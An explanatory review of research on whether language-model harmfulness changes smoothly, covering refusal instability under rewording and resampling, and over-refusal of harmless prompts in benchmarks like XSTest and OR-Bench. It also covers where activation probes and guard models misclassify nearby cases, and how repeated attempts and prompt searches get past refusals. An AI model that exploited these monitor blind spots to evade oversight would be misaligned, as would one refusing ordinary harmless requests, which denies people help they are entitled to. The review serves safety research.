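# Is Harmfulness a Smooth Function of What a Language Model Represents?

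## What would it mean for harmfulness to be smooth?

Harmfulness is smooth if small changes to a request to a language model, or to the model's answer, make only small changes to how harmful it is. Many automatic safeguards around chatbots and AI agents rely on this assumption, which is usually unstated. They are trained on examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless, and they treat a new case like the labelled cases it resembles. If harmfulness can jump between two cases that a safeguard can barely tell apart, the safeguard will let through some dangerous requests and block some innocent ones.

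Whether the smoothness assumption holds depends on what "harmfulness" and "small" mean. We could measure harmfulness by whether the model declines a request, how high a grader scores the answer for harm, or whether the answer leads to real injury. A change that barely affects one of these measures can reverse the result of another.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design, the decoder-only transformer. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding. This is the initial value of the token's residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Inside a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a feedforward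 block transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. The system picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

An activation is the vector at a given token and layer. Researchers study activations because simple tools can often extract meaning from them. The linear representation hypothesis is that properties of the input correspond to directions in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction. The further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the model represents fur. Activations for different cats are close together because cats share many such properties.

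### Refusals, jailbreaks and monitors

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and comply with the rest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes conventional refusal training as a binary judgement about the intent behind a request, and proposes penalising unsafe answers in proportion to their severity instead. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks are common enough that *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) assumes refusal training alone will not stop malicious users.

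So developers add monitors. A guard model is a separate model that reads the text and labels it safe or unsafe. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations of the model already answering the request. In its simplest form it computes

s(h) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is an activation, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the score passes a threshold, the system intervenes. Kramár and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built probes for spotting cyberattack requests to Gemini, the company's main model. A probe costs little because the model computes the activations anyway, whereas a guard model of similar ability to the main one could double the bill. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, score every token as it arrives. In one harmful request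 that they plot, the score climbs from near zero to the alarm threshold within 19 tokens.

### Four maps

In mathematics, a map is a rule that assigns an output to each input. Asking whether harmfulness is smooth conflates at least four maps.

One function maps wording to activations. Text is discrete, so no prompt lies halfway between "withhold" and "administer", but the embeddings that tokens are converted into can vary continuously. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that for common choices of network components, the last token's activation is a real-analytic function of the input embeddings, which means it has derivatives of every order and no jumps or corners. They also proved that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same last-token activation, and they found no collisions in billions of comparisons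 across six models. The activation therefore preserves the wording in full. But two activations can differ and still be very close together, even when their prompts have opposite consequences.

Another map takes activations to refusal or compliance. The probabilities of the next token vary continuously with the final activation, because softmax is continuous, but the answer itself can change abruptly. Suppose a model's answer will open with either a refusal or compliance, and a slight change in the activation raises the probability of refusal from 0.49 to 0.51. A system that always picks the likelier opening switches from complying to refusing, while a system that samples at random refuses only slightly more often.

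How harmful an answer is judged to be depends partly on how the grader works. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) had two language models score answers between 0 and 1 in ten categories of harm, and used the highest category score. Alfano and colleagues used a model that works through a fixed graph of policy questions and labels each stretch of a conversation harmful or harmless, leaving it unlabelled where the possible paths lead to different labels. For the same answers, a scheme with intermediate scores can show a gradual change in harmfulness where a yes-or-no scheme shows a sudden jump.

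The last map is from an answer to its actual danger, meaning the expected harm from giving that answer to that person. This danger depends on facts outside the text, including whether the instructions work, what the person already knows, and what they intend to do. A grader who cannot check a quantity in a set of instructions may give the right and wrong versions the same score, although only the right one works. A grader may also give very different scores to a menacing answer and a bland one that contain the same information.

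### Continuity and the Lipschitz constant

A function f is continuous at a point x if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is some distance δ > 0 such that

d(x, y) < δ implies |f(x) − f(y)| < ε.

In words, you can keep the change in output as small as you like by keeping the change in input small enough. The definition puts no limit on how small "small enough" has to be. For that one needs the Lipschitz condition,

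|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y) for all x and y.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest L for which the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. With L = 2, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2. With L = 1,000, a harm score could go from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.001, and the function would still be continuous. When one function is applied after another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of their constants, so several moderately steep functions in sequence can produce a much steeper one.

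For transformers, a finite Lipschitz constant may be of little use. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no finite constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. However, *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a model has finitely many possible inputs, so they are bounded, and on a bounded set attention does have a finite constant. But the known bounds on this constant grow with the length of the text and the size of the vectors, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026).

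In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the Lipschitz bound small by enforcing a limit on it. Their 145-million-parameter transformer reached 21% accuracy on internet text with a bound of 10, but matching the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary baseline required a bound of 10^264. That figure combines the worst cases of the individual components, and they report that the network operates far from it. The bound is therefore too large to be a useful guarantee, and the function's actual steepness has to be measured.

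### Close by which measure?

The formulas above require us to choose a distance, d. A crude choice often works for images. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) gives the example of a picture of a dog, which is still a picture of a dog after a few pixels change. A crude choice works less well for text, because a small change is more likely to alter the meaning.

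The most literal way to measure the distance between two texts is to count token edits, but this can place contradictory instructions closer together than equivalent ones. One edit turns "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug", whereas a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same pattern in word overlap, the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two texts together. Overlap averaged about 0.72 between an instruction and its natural reversal, and about 0.06 between an instruction and a full restatement of it.

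Sentence embeddings, which are supposed to do better, can also give texts with opposite meanings a high similarity score. A separate encoder model turns each text into a single vector, and similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The withhold/administer pair scored 0.9608. Frias found it while auditing a deployed check meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. The check flagged only pairs scoring below 0.60, and it missed all 56 of the meaning-breaking edits in the test. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similar result with a different encoder. Two slightly different versions of a sentence about grant funding scored 0.96, and negating one of them raised the score to 0.98.

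Frias's results suggest that stronger encoders do register a reversal, but that differences in wording outweigh it in ordinary text. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had the same word overlap, the two best of nine encoder configurations separated them with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. (AUROC here is the chance that a random paraphrase scores as more similar than a random reversal; 0.5 is guessing.) The test sets were small, with ten pairs per cell.

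For a probe, the relevant distance is between the model's own activations, but the model's behaviour does not always determine that distance. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one can stretch or skew the vectors that feed the output step and make the opposite change to the output matrix without changing any probability. For example, doubling one coordinate and halving the matching weights changes the distances between activations but not the model's behaviour. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that any claim about distances or angles between activations presupposes a decision about which transformations only redescribe the same model. Which transformations qualify depends on where in the model the activations are. Certain transformations inside attention preserve behaviour and leave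 no fixed notion of angle for the vectors there, but they do not affect the residual stream.

Activation distance may still carry information about meaning. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) argue that the values of a concept can lie on a curved surface in activation space, and that cosine similarity may reflect the shortest path between two values along that surface. They found support for the theory's assumptions and predictions in text embeddings and token activations.

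A Lipschitz constant therefore depends on how distance is measured. Suppose a grader gave "withhold" a harm score of 0 and "administer" a score of 1. The difference in score is always 1, but the smallest possible L varies with the distance. If distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, the two are 0.0392 apart and L must be at least 25.5. If it is the straight-line distance between the same vectors scaled to length 1, they are 0.28 apart and L must be at least 3.6. If it is the number of token edits, they are 1 apart and L must be at least 1.

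### Why "continuous" is not enough

Every function on a set of isolated points is continuous, because δ can be smaller than the gap to the nearest neighbour, which leaves no other point to violate the definition. Claims about continuity therefore become interesting only when researchers place prompts in a continuous space. Munshi and colleagues do this in two ways, with a sentence encoder and with a pair of coordinates, each from 0 to 1, for how indirect a prompt is and how much authority it invokes. They state that their claims hold in those spaces and not under token edits.

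Even in a continuous space the bare word promises little. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, who prove theorems about defences under smoothness assumptions, invoke a classical result, the Tietze extension theorem, by which any finite set of scores extends to a continuous function on the whole space. A companion result, due to McShane and Whitney, supplies a Lipschitz one. The recipe is short. Given scores g₁, g₂, … at distinct points x₁, x₂, …, let L be the largest ratio |gᵢ − gⱼ| / d(xᵢ, xⱼ) among all pairs, and set

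f(x) = the minimum over i of gᵢ + L · d(x, xᵢ).

If we assigned each of a hundred prompts a harm score of 0 or 1 by coin toss, this formula would still fit a continuous function through all of them. So no finite experiment could refute continuity, but an experiment can set a lower bound on L. For any two observed points with different scores, L must be at least the difference in their scores divided by the distance between them.

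On the map of indirectness and authority, Munshi and colleagues estimated L = 6.75 for Llama-3-8B, a small open model. Bhatt and colleagues estimated 6.13 for GPT-5-mini and 23.63 for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Scores on this scale differ by at most 1, so a slope of 23.63 can only come from points within about 0.042 of each other, which are neighbouring cells on their 25-by-25 grid. The score therefore changed by nearly its whole range between adjacent cells, which is about the steepest change a grid that coarse can show. The GPT-5-mini estimate uses only 14 filled cells out of 625, and there could easily be steeper slopes in the gaps.

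### A step in the outcome, a slope in the risk

Actual danger is expected harm, which can be smooth even when realised harm is not. Let x be how detailed an answer is, from 0 to 1, and suppose harm occurs if and only if x is at least some threshold t. Realised harm is then a step function, equal to 0 below t and 1 from t upwards, and it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Now suppose nobody knows t, and every value between 0.4 and 0.6 is equally likely. The probability of harm is the probability that t is no greater than x:

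- 0 for x below 0.4
- (x − 0.4) / 0.2 for x between 0.4 and 0.6
- 1 for x above 0.6

That is a ramp with slope 5, so the Lipschitz constant is 5. If the true threshold happens to be 0.5, going from x = 0.49 to x = 0.51 changes the outcome from no harm to harm, but the risk anyone could have estimated beforehand rises only from 45% to 55%.

The slope is gentle only because t is spread out. If the interval narrows to between 0.49 and 0.51, the slope becomes 50. The spread may reflect ignorance or differences among people, since an expert needs less detail than a novice. For a company answering thousands of strangers, risk rises gradually even if each of them has a sharp threshold, but for someone who knew a particular person's threshold exactly, it would again jump from 0 to 1. Risk can also rise abruptly as the wording changes, because the slope is measured with respect to x. If one added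 sentence takes an answer from 0.39 to 0.61, the risk goes from 0 to 1.

### What monitors need

*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) lists smoothness as the most basic assumption in machine learning: if x ≈ y, then generally f(x) ≈ f(y). We need this assumption to use a labelled example to judge any other input. Suppose a request has a true harm score of 0.1 and a monitor should raise the alarm at 0.5. If harmfulness has Lipschitz constant L, every request less than 0.4/L away is also below the alarm level. That distance is 0.08 for L = 5 and 0.016 for L = 25.

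If the radius shrinks fivefold, covering the same region of a d-dimensional space takes roughly 5^d times as many examples, which is nearly ten million times as many for d = 10. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that learners relying on smoothness alone need examples to trace every rise and fall of the function, and that the number of rises and falls can grow exponentially with the number of interacting factors. They propose first learning a space in which simple distances work. Using a probe assumes that the language model's training has already produced such a space.

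The simple probe defined earlier also has a steepness limit. Its score can change by at most ‖w‖/4 per unit of straight-line distance, where ‖w‖ is the length of its weight vector, so two very close activations get nearly equal scores. But because the threshold turns the score into a yes or a no, the probe can still separate very close cases if harmfulness jumps exactly where the score crosses the threshold. That crossing is a flat surface in activation space. If the true boundary curves or runs at a different angle, some cases can land on the wrong side. Moving the threshold shifts the surface without bending or turning it, so the probe can catch more attacks that way only by risking more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose cyber misuse as their test case partly because harmful prompts there closely resemble legitimate defensive ones.

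Assuming smoothness can work even in that domain. Alfano and colleagues' probe was a small recurrent network rather than a single weighted sum. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful stretches of conversation, compared with 72.7% for a guard model. A small classifier on activations can therefore detect much of what separates harmful from harmless in their data. However, a language model assigned the labels by applying a written policy, so the 93.1% measures agreement with its judgments of harmfulness. Actual danger could still change abruptly where those labels do not.

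## How much does a model's behaviour change when only the wording changes?

Rewording a request usually has little effect on a model's overall refusal rate, but it can change the answer to a particular request. Some of these changes aren't caused by the wording, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Any test of rewording therefore needs a baseline measure of how often the answer changes when the same prompt is repeated.

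### Asking the same question again

Chatbots usually choose each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0 the chatbot always takes the most likely token, and at 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. A number called the random seed determines the result of each draw.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters), using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. When only the seed varied, this share averaged 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

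The 7.8% is surprising because temperature 0 is supposed to remove the randomness. Larsen thinks the likely cause is rounding differences in the hardware, which can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. The grader was also inconsistent. For nine requests to one model, it gave different labels to five identical answers. Many of the flips were only between refusal and partial compliance. Counting partial compliance as refusal cut the average flip rate from 24.9% to 11.4%, while counting it as compliance cut it to 17.8%.

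The instability was concentrated in requests whose harmfulness is debatable. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. By that standard, 89% of copyright requests and none of the self-harm requests were unstable. This pattern is compatible with smoothness, since the probability of refusal may change gradually from clear cases to borderline ones.

A small probability of compliance still matters if someone can keep asking. If the model complies with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one compliance in n attempts is

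1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 63%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports this pattern for unmodified harmful requests. They rarely succeeded on a single attempt, but their measured success rates were substantially higher over 100 repetitions, by an amount that depended on the evaluator. One evaluator that only checks for refusal phrases gave a 100% success rate, because every request had at least one answer without such a phrase. Some answers without refusal phrases are incoherent and useless.

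### The same request in other words

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of wording from that of chance. They took 370 harmful requests, prepared four other versions of each (including a paraphrase and a translation), and sent all five versions to five models at temperature 0. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Claude judged whether each answer contained usable harmful content.

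The average rate of unsafe answers changed little with the wording, staying between 8% and 13% across the five versions. Of 20 comparisons between a reworded version and the original, only six showed a statistically significant change, and five of those were decreases.

Individual requests were less stable. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of requests got a safe answer in the original wording but an unsafe answer in at least one of the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of requests in the original wording and to 27.8% in at least one version. Zhou and colleagues also sent each request in its original wording five times to two of the models. The text of the answers often varied between repeats, but the safety label didn't change for any of the 370 requests. The new failures at temperature 0 therefore came from the change in wording.

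The failures were not scattered at random, however. If the five versions had failed independently, between 26% and 58% of requests would have produced an unsafe answer at least once, whereas the real range was 12% to 28%. A request that fails in one wording is therefore more likely than average to fail in another, which is what we would expect if the models responded partly to meaning. (Three of the four rewordings came from the same translation software, which probably accounts for some of the overlap.)

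In an older pair of models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the effect of small changes also depended on what the user asked for. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports overall compliance of about 4% to 5%. Slight changes to the prompt turned more than 20% of refusals into compliance for some kinds of harmful text, but none for executable malware.

The graders in these experiments are also language models, and wording affects them too. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rephrasing the grader's instructions without changing their meaning could move the measured rate of harmful answers by more than 20 percentage points. Comparing wordings under one grader is therefore more reliable than comparing results from different studies.

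### Requests that could be innocent or not

Most of the requests so far were plainly harmful, but Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied ambiguous ones in *OpenSafeIntent*. They built 805 prompts in 115 sets, each based on a single task. Each set contains a benign version, a malicious version, a dual-use version that could serve either purpose, and four paraphrases of the dual-use version. One language model wrote the prompts, another filtered them, and four people checked the result. The researchers then tested 20 models and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the answers.

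They report two measures of safety. Let S be 1 if the grader considers an answer safe and 0 if not, and let b, d and m stand for the benign, dual-use and malicious versions. Over N sets,

- mean safety = the sum of (S_b + S_d + S_m) over all sets, divided by 3N
- triplet safety = the sum of (S_b × S_d × S_m) over all sets, divided by N

Mean safety is the share of answers that are safe, and triplet safety is the share of sets in which all three answers are safe. Suppose a model gives 60 unsafe answers across 100 sets of three. Its mean safety is 80% regardless of which sets contain those answers. Its triplet safety is also 80% if they fill 20 sets, but only 40% if they fall in 60 different sets. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar mean safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety.

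The paraphrases test smoothness better than the triplets because only the wording changes. The three versions in a triplet differ in intent, so a good model should treat them differently. High triplet safety also doesn't show that a model is smooth, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. On average across models, all five wordings of a dual-use request got safe answers in 53.24% of sets and unsafe answers in 21.39%. The answers were mixed in the remaining 25.37%.

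It is unclear how much of that quarter is due to wording, because chance could account for much of it. Most of the models ran at their default temperatures, and Uppaal and colleagues did not measure how often repeating the same wording would give mixed answers. A model with a 10% chance of answering unsafely, whatever the wording, would give a mix of safe and unsafe answers in 41% of sets of five.

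The yes-or-no safety label also exaggerates some of the changes. Uppaal and colleagues gave each answer a utility score equal to its helpfulness if it was safe and zero if it was unsafe, so an answer could lose all its utility by becoming slightly more harmful. For GPT-5.4, the gap in utility between the best and worst wording of a request averaged 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.08 among safe answers. Most of the variation therefore came from answers switching between safe and unsafe. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was 0.32 overall and still 0.23 among safe answers, so its helpfulness varied a good deal even when its safety did not.

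Models can also respond to an ambiguous request without either refusing or fully complying. Uppaal and colleagues sorted the dual-use answers by type:

| Type of answer | Share of dual-use answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer on the requested topic | 22.01% | 58.14% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54.18% | 18.65% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 21.60% | 52.06% |

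Refusals made up the other 2% or so. The grader marked high-level answers unsafe slightly more often than direct ones, the opposite of what we would expect if harmfulness rose steadily with detail. Uppaal and colleagues argue that a general answer can still reveal mechanisms and weak points. Or the models may have kept to generalities when a request was especially risky, in which case the vagueness did not cause the higher rate. The grader may also have been too lenient, since its harm scores for dual-use answers averaged 0.71 lower than those of human raters on a scale from 0 to 3.

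### Mapping the harm scores

Munshi and colleagues tried to map how harmful a model's answers are across a range of wordings. They used the two coordinates described earlier, a prompt's indirectness and how much authority it invokes, to form a 25 by 25 grid. An automated search generated 15,000 prompts for each model. A language model assigned each prompt to a cell, and the researchers kept only the prompt with the highest harm score in each cell.

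The three main maps look very different. On Llama-3-8B, the search filled 394 of the 625 cells, and 370 of those (93.9%) scored above 0.5. The average score was 0.93, with only a few narrow channels of lower scores. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 146 of the 227 filled cells (64.3%) scored above 0.5, with low-scoring cells scattered among them. None of GPT-5-Mini's roughly 450 filled cells scored above 0.5.

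GPT-5-Mini seems safer than the other two models, but its ceiling of exactly 0.50 may be an artefact of the scoring. The score gives equal weight to the judges' safe-or-unsafe votes and to their probabilities, so an answer probably cannot score above 0.50 unless at least one judge votes it unsafe. One of the other search methods that Munshi and colleagues tried also stopped at exactly 0.50 on GPT-OSS-20B, although their main search reached 1.0 on that model.

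The Lipschitz constant of 6.75 comes from the Llama map and could refer to distance in the square or between sentence embeddings. The companion paper by Bhatt and colleagues, largely the same team, calculates its constants from differences between filled cells, which suggests that the constant here also refers to distance in the square. If so, the score could go from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/6.75, or about 0.15, which is less than four cells on a map 25 cells wide. If it instead refers to distance between embeddings scaled to length 1, the score could change by the same amount between two sentences with a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

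Munshi and colleagues describe the maps as smooth surfaces, but they also report abrupt changes at particular levels of authority. On the Llama map, narrow bands of low scores cross the plateau at authority levels of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. They say small changes in the coordinates can flip GPT-OSS-20B between high and low scores.

They also report that every unsafe cell in the Llama map exceeds the 0.5 threshold by at least 0.375. No cell therefore scored between 0.5 and 0.875, which implies a step in the map. The centres of adjacent cells are 0.04 apart, so the slope is at least 0.375/0.04, or about 9.4, wherever a low cell borders a high one. This is steeper than the published constant of 6.75, which may come from a smoothed version of the map or from distances between something other than cell centres.

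Such an estimate is only a lower bound, and it tends to rise as the search fills more cells. Bhatt and colleagues' estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 11.44 with 9 filled cells to 23.63 with 82.

Keeping only the worst prompt in each cell can also make a model's behaviour look more uniform than it is. Suppose that 7% of the prompts in every cell scored high, and that the search spread its 15,000 prompts evenly over the 394 filled cells, about 38 to a cell. The chance of finding at least one high score in a cell would be 1 − 0.93^38, or 94%. This is almost exactly the share of high cells on the Llama map, even though 93% of the prompts in this example scored low. The true share of high-scoring prompts for Llama-3-8B may well be above 7%, but it can't be worked out from the map.

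The choice of coordinates can also make behaviour look more abrupt than it is. Neither coordinate records the topic, so one cell might hold a prompt about fraud and its neighbour a prompt about violence. A sharp change between them could be due to the topic rather than the wording. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that the real structure probably has more than two dimensions. Their maps are good evidence that unsafe answers can follow many styles of request, but they provide little evidence about how quickly harmfulness changes when someone rewords one request.

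### Harmless requests that sound harmful

A model that responds to words rather than meaning should also refuse innocent requests that contain alarming words. XSTest, a widely used test of this, includes 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. When Zhou and colleagues reworded these prompts, between 6% and 18% of them went from answered to refused, depending on the model. Rewording produced new refusals of safe requests at about the same rate as new failures to refuse harmful ones.

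Current models do well on XSTest in its original wording. In August 2026, Jordan sent more than 7,000 prompts from existing tests to six commercial models (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*). OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject are newer collections of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, and HarmBench contains harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model itself refused.

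| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

The figures for Opus 5 need correcting because a separate classifier blocked many requests before the model could finish an answer. It stopped another 34.6% of HarmBench requests, bringing the total to 94.3%, and another 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard requests.

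Among these six models, those that refused more of the harmful requests generally refused more of the harmless ones too, as happens when developers make a model more cautious without making it better at telling the two apart. But this pattern is not inevitable. Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it answered harmful ones unsafely. On the OR-Bench prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B did each less than 1% of the time. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. The study's two graders agreed well about refusals but much less about which answers were unsafe.

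Most mistaken refusals recur when the model is given the same prompt again, so sampling several answers and taking the majority would leave most of these errors in place. When Jordan submitted the refused harmless prompts four more times, only 1.9% to 15.0% of them got a mixture of refusals and answers, depending on the model. Under a more permissive rule for cases where the graders disagreed, the range was 22% to 35%.

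### How robust are current models?

A model can refuse nearly every harmful request as people normally phrase it and still give answers that judges consider very harmful when the phrasing changes. The HarmBench column in Jordan's results measures only how models respond to plain harmful requests, not how they respond to someone trying to get around their safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 98.4% of the HarmBench requests, but Munshi and colleagues also ran a shorter search on it, with 3,000 prompts, and found scores above 0.5 in about 95 cells and a peak of 0.97. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had about 85 such cells and a peak of 0.98. These are judged scores, and the answers may or may not have been useful to an attacker.

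The search results are consistent with both gradual change and sudden jumps in behaviour, because a search over thousands of prompts can reach successful wordings very far from where it began.

### Are newer models smoother?

Newer models clearly have better average scores on some benchmarks, such as XSTest. It is harder to say whether their behaviour also changes less abruptly when a request is reworded. Testing this would require giving several generations of models the same harmful requests in different wordings, counting how often each model switches between refusing and complying, and subtracting the switches that occur even when the wording stays the same.

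The best evidence that rewording need not change recent models' behaviour comes from medical ethics. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clinical cases in which values conflict. Paraphrases that changed between 20% and 100% of the words in the relevant phrases flipped the models' decisions no more often than asking the same question again did. Reversing the ethical content flipped them far more often. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found something similar for guard models that oversee AI agents. Rewording a text in English changed their verdicts by at most 1.4 percentage points more than ordinary noise did. Both results are what we would expect from a system that responds to meaning, but neither shows that chatbots are now as consistent when harmful requests are reworded.

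Progress at telling similar requests apart has not been uniform, either. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 sets of three biology prompts. Each set has the same task framing but a different target protein, classed as benign, borderline or dual-use. They sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models. Refusal rates on these identical prompts ran from almost zero to about 95%. To measure how well a model distinguished the prompts, they used

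J = refusal rate on dual-use prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts

J is 1 if a model refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 if it refuses both equally often. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787. Claude Opus 4.7 was worse than earlier Opus versions at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. Its J was 65% lower, and it refused no more of the dual-use prompts. Refusing dual-use prompts is not always right, though, since they describe legitimate research.

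The model itself may not be responsible for that decline. Nearly all of the Anthropic refusals in the study cited safety policy, and Weidener and colleagues think the pattern reflects the whole system through which users reach the model. Jordan's data support the idea that such systems matter, since the separate classifier accounted for 50.1% of Opus 5's refusals. In a product built this way, both the classifier and the model affect how abruptly refusals begin as the wording changes.

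## What happens to a model's output when its activations are moved slightly?

As researchers move a model's activations steadily in one direction, the output often barely changes at first and then changes a great deal over a short distance. They found this by altering activations directly, partway through a computation, which allows much smaller steps than any change of wording. How far they can move the activations before the output shifts depends heavily on the direction.

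### Moving from one prompt to another

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually changed a model's activation from that of one prompt to that of another. In one pair, the prompts were unfinished sentences about a house, the first ending with "very" and the second with "in".

1. Run both prompts and record the last token's activation after the first layer. Call these A and B.
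2. Run the first prompt again, but replace A with A + α(B − A). At α = 0 nothing has changed, at α = 1 the activation is B, and at α = 0.5 it is halfway between them.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and record the last token's activation after the final layer, from which the model computes its next-token probabilities.
4. Measure the straight-line distance d(α) between this final activation and the one from the unaltered run.

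They did this for 50 evenly spaced values of α and divided each distance by d(1), so that every curve starts at 0 and ends at 1. If the output moved in proportion to the activation, the curve would be a straight line with slope 1.

On Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, three pairs of dissimilar prompts gave curves that were nearly flat at both ends with a sharp jump between. Three pairs of similar prompts, such as sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues concluded that activation space contains "stable regions", inside which the output hardly changes, and that dissimilar prompts lie in different regions. Other researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus.

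The next test used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books and five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen2 and OLMo families. The jumps were steeper in larger models. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines, and the curves became sharper as training went on. So the plateaus result from training, not from the transformer design alone.

These jumps are steep but not necessarily discontinuous. A slope of 10 means the output changes ten times as fast as it would along a straight line, so it could complete the change in a tenth of the distance. With only 50 values of α, the experiment could not detect a slope much above 50.

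The link between stable regions and meaning is weaker than the link with training. In another analysis of Qwen2-0.5B, the pairs with the gentlest curves consistently ended in the same token, whatever the passages were about. In one pair, a passage about an old man on a path and a passage about reading both ended in "a". After a single layer, the activation probably still reflects mostly the last token, so A and B would be close together in these pairs, and any function without corners looks straight over a short enough distance. Dividing by d(1) also hides how far the output moved in total, so a straight line could represent a small change or a large one.

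### Later tests on other models

These experiments are two years old and used models that were small even then. Janiak and colleagues mention similar results for the GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama families, with Google's Gemma as a "notable exception" that they did not explain. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Heimersheim worked on both studies. The two findings may not conflict, because the later study rotated activations towards chosen directions instead of moving between prompts. Gemma may differ from other models in how its activations are arranged. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) found that activations cluster mainly by token in Gemma-2-2B and more by meaning in Llama-3.1-8B, but it did not test whether this affects plateaus.

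If the trend with size continues, the largest current models have sharper boundaries than any of these models, but the evidence for the trend only covers models up to 7 billion parameters.

### What a jump means for a probe

A plateau followed by a jump is awkward for a simple probe. Before the final squeeze into the range from 0 to 1, a probe's score is w · h + b. Along the path from A to B, this score is

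(1 − α)(w · A + b) + α(w · B + b)

which changes at a constant rate. Suppose it is −1 at A and 3 at B, and the probe raises the alarm above 0. The alarm begins at α = 0.25. If the model's output does not jump until α = 0.5, then between those points the probe flags an activation that still produces nearly the same output as A. With other numbers the probe would be late instead of early. It can be right about both prompts and wrong about much of the path between them.

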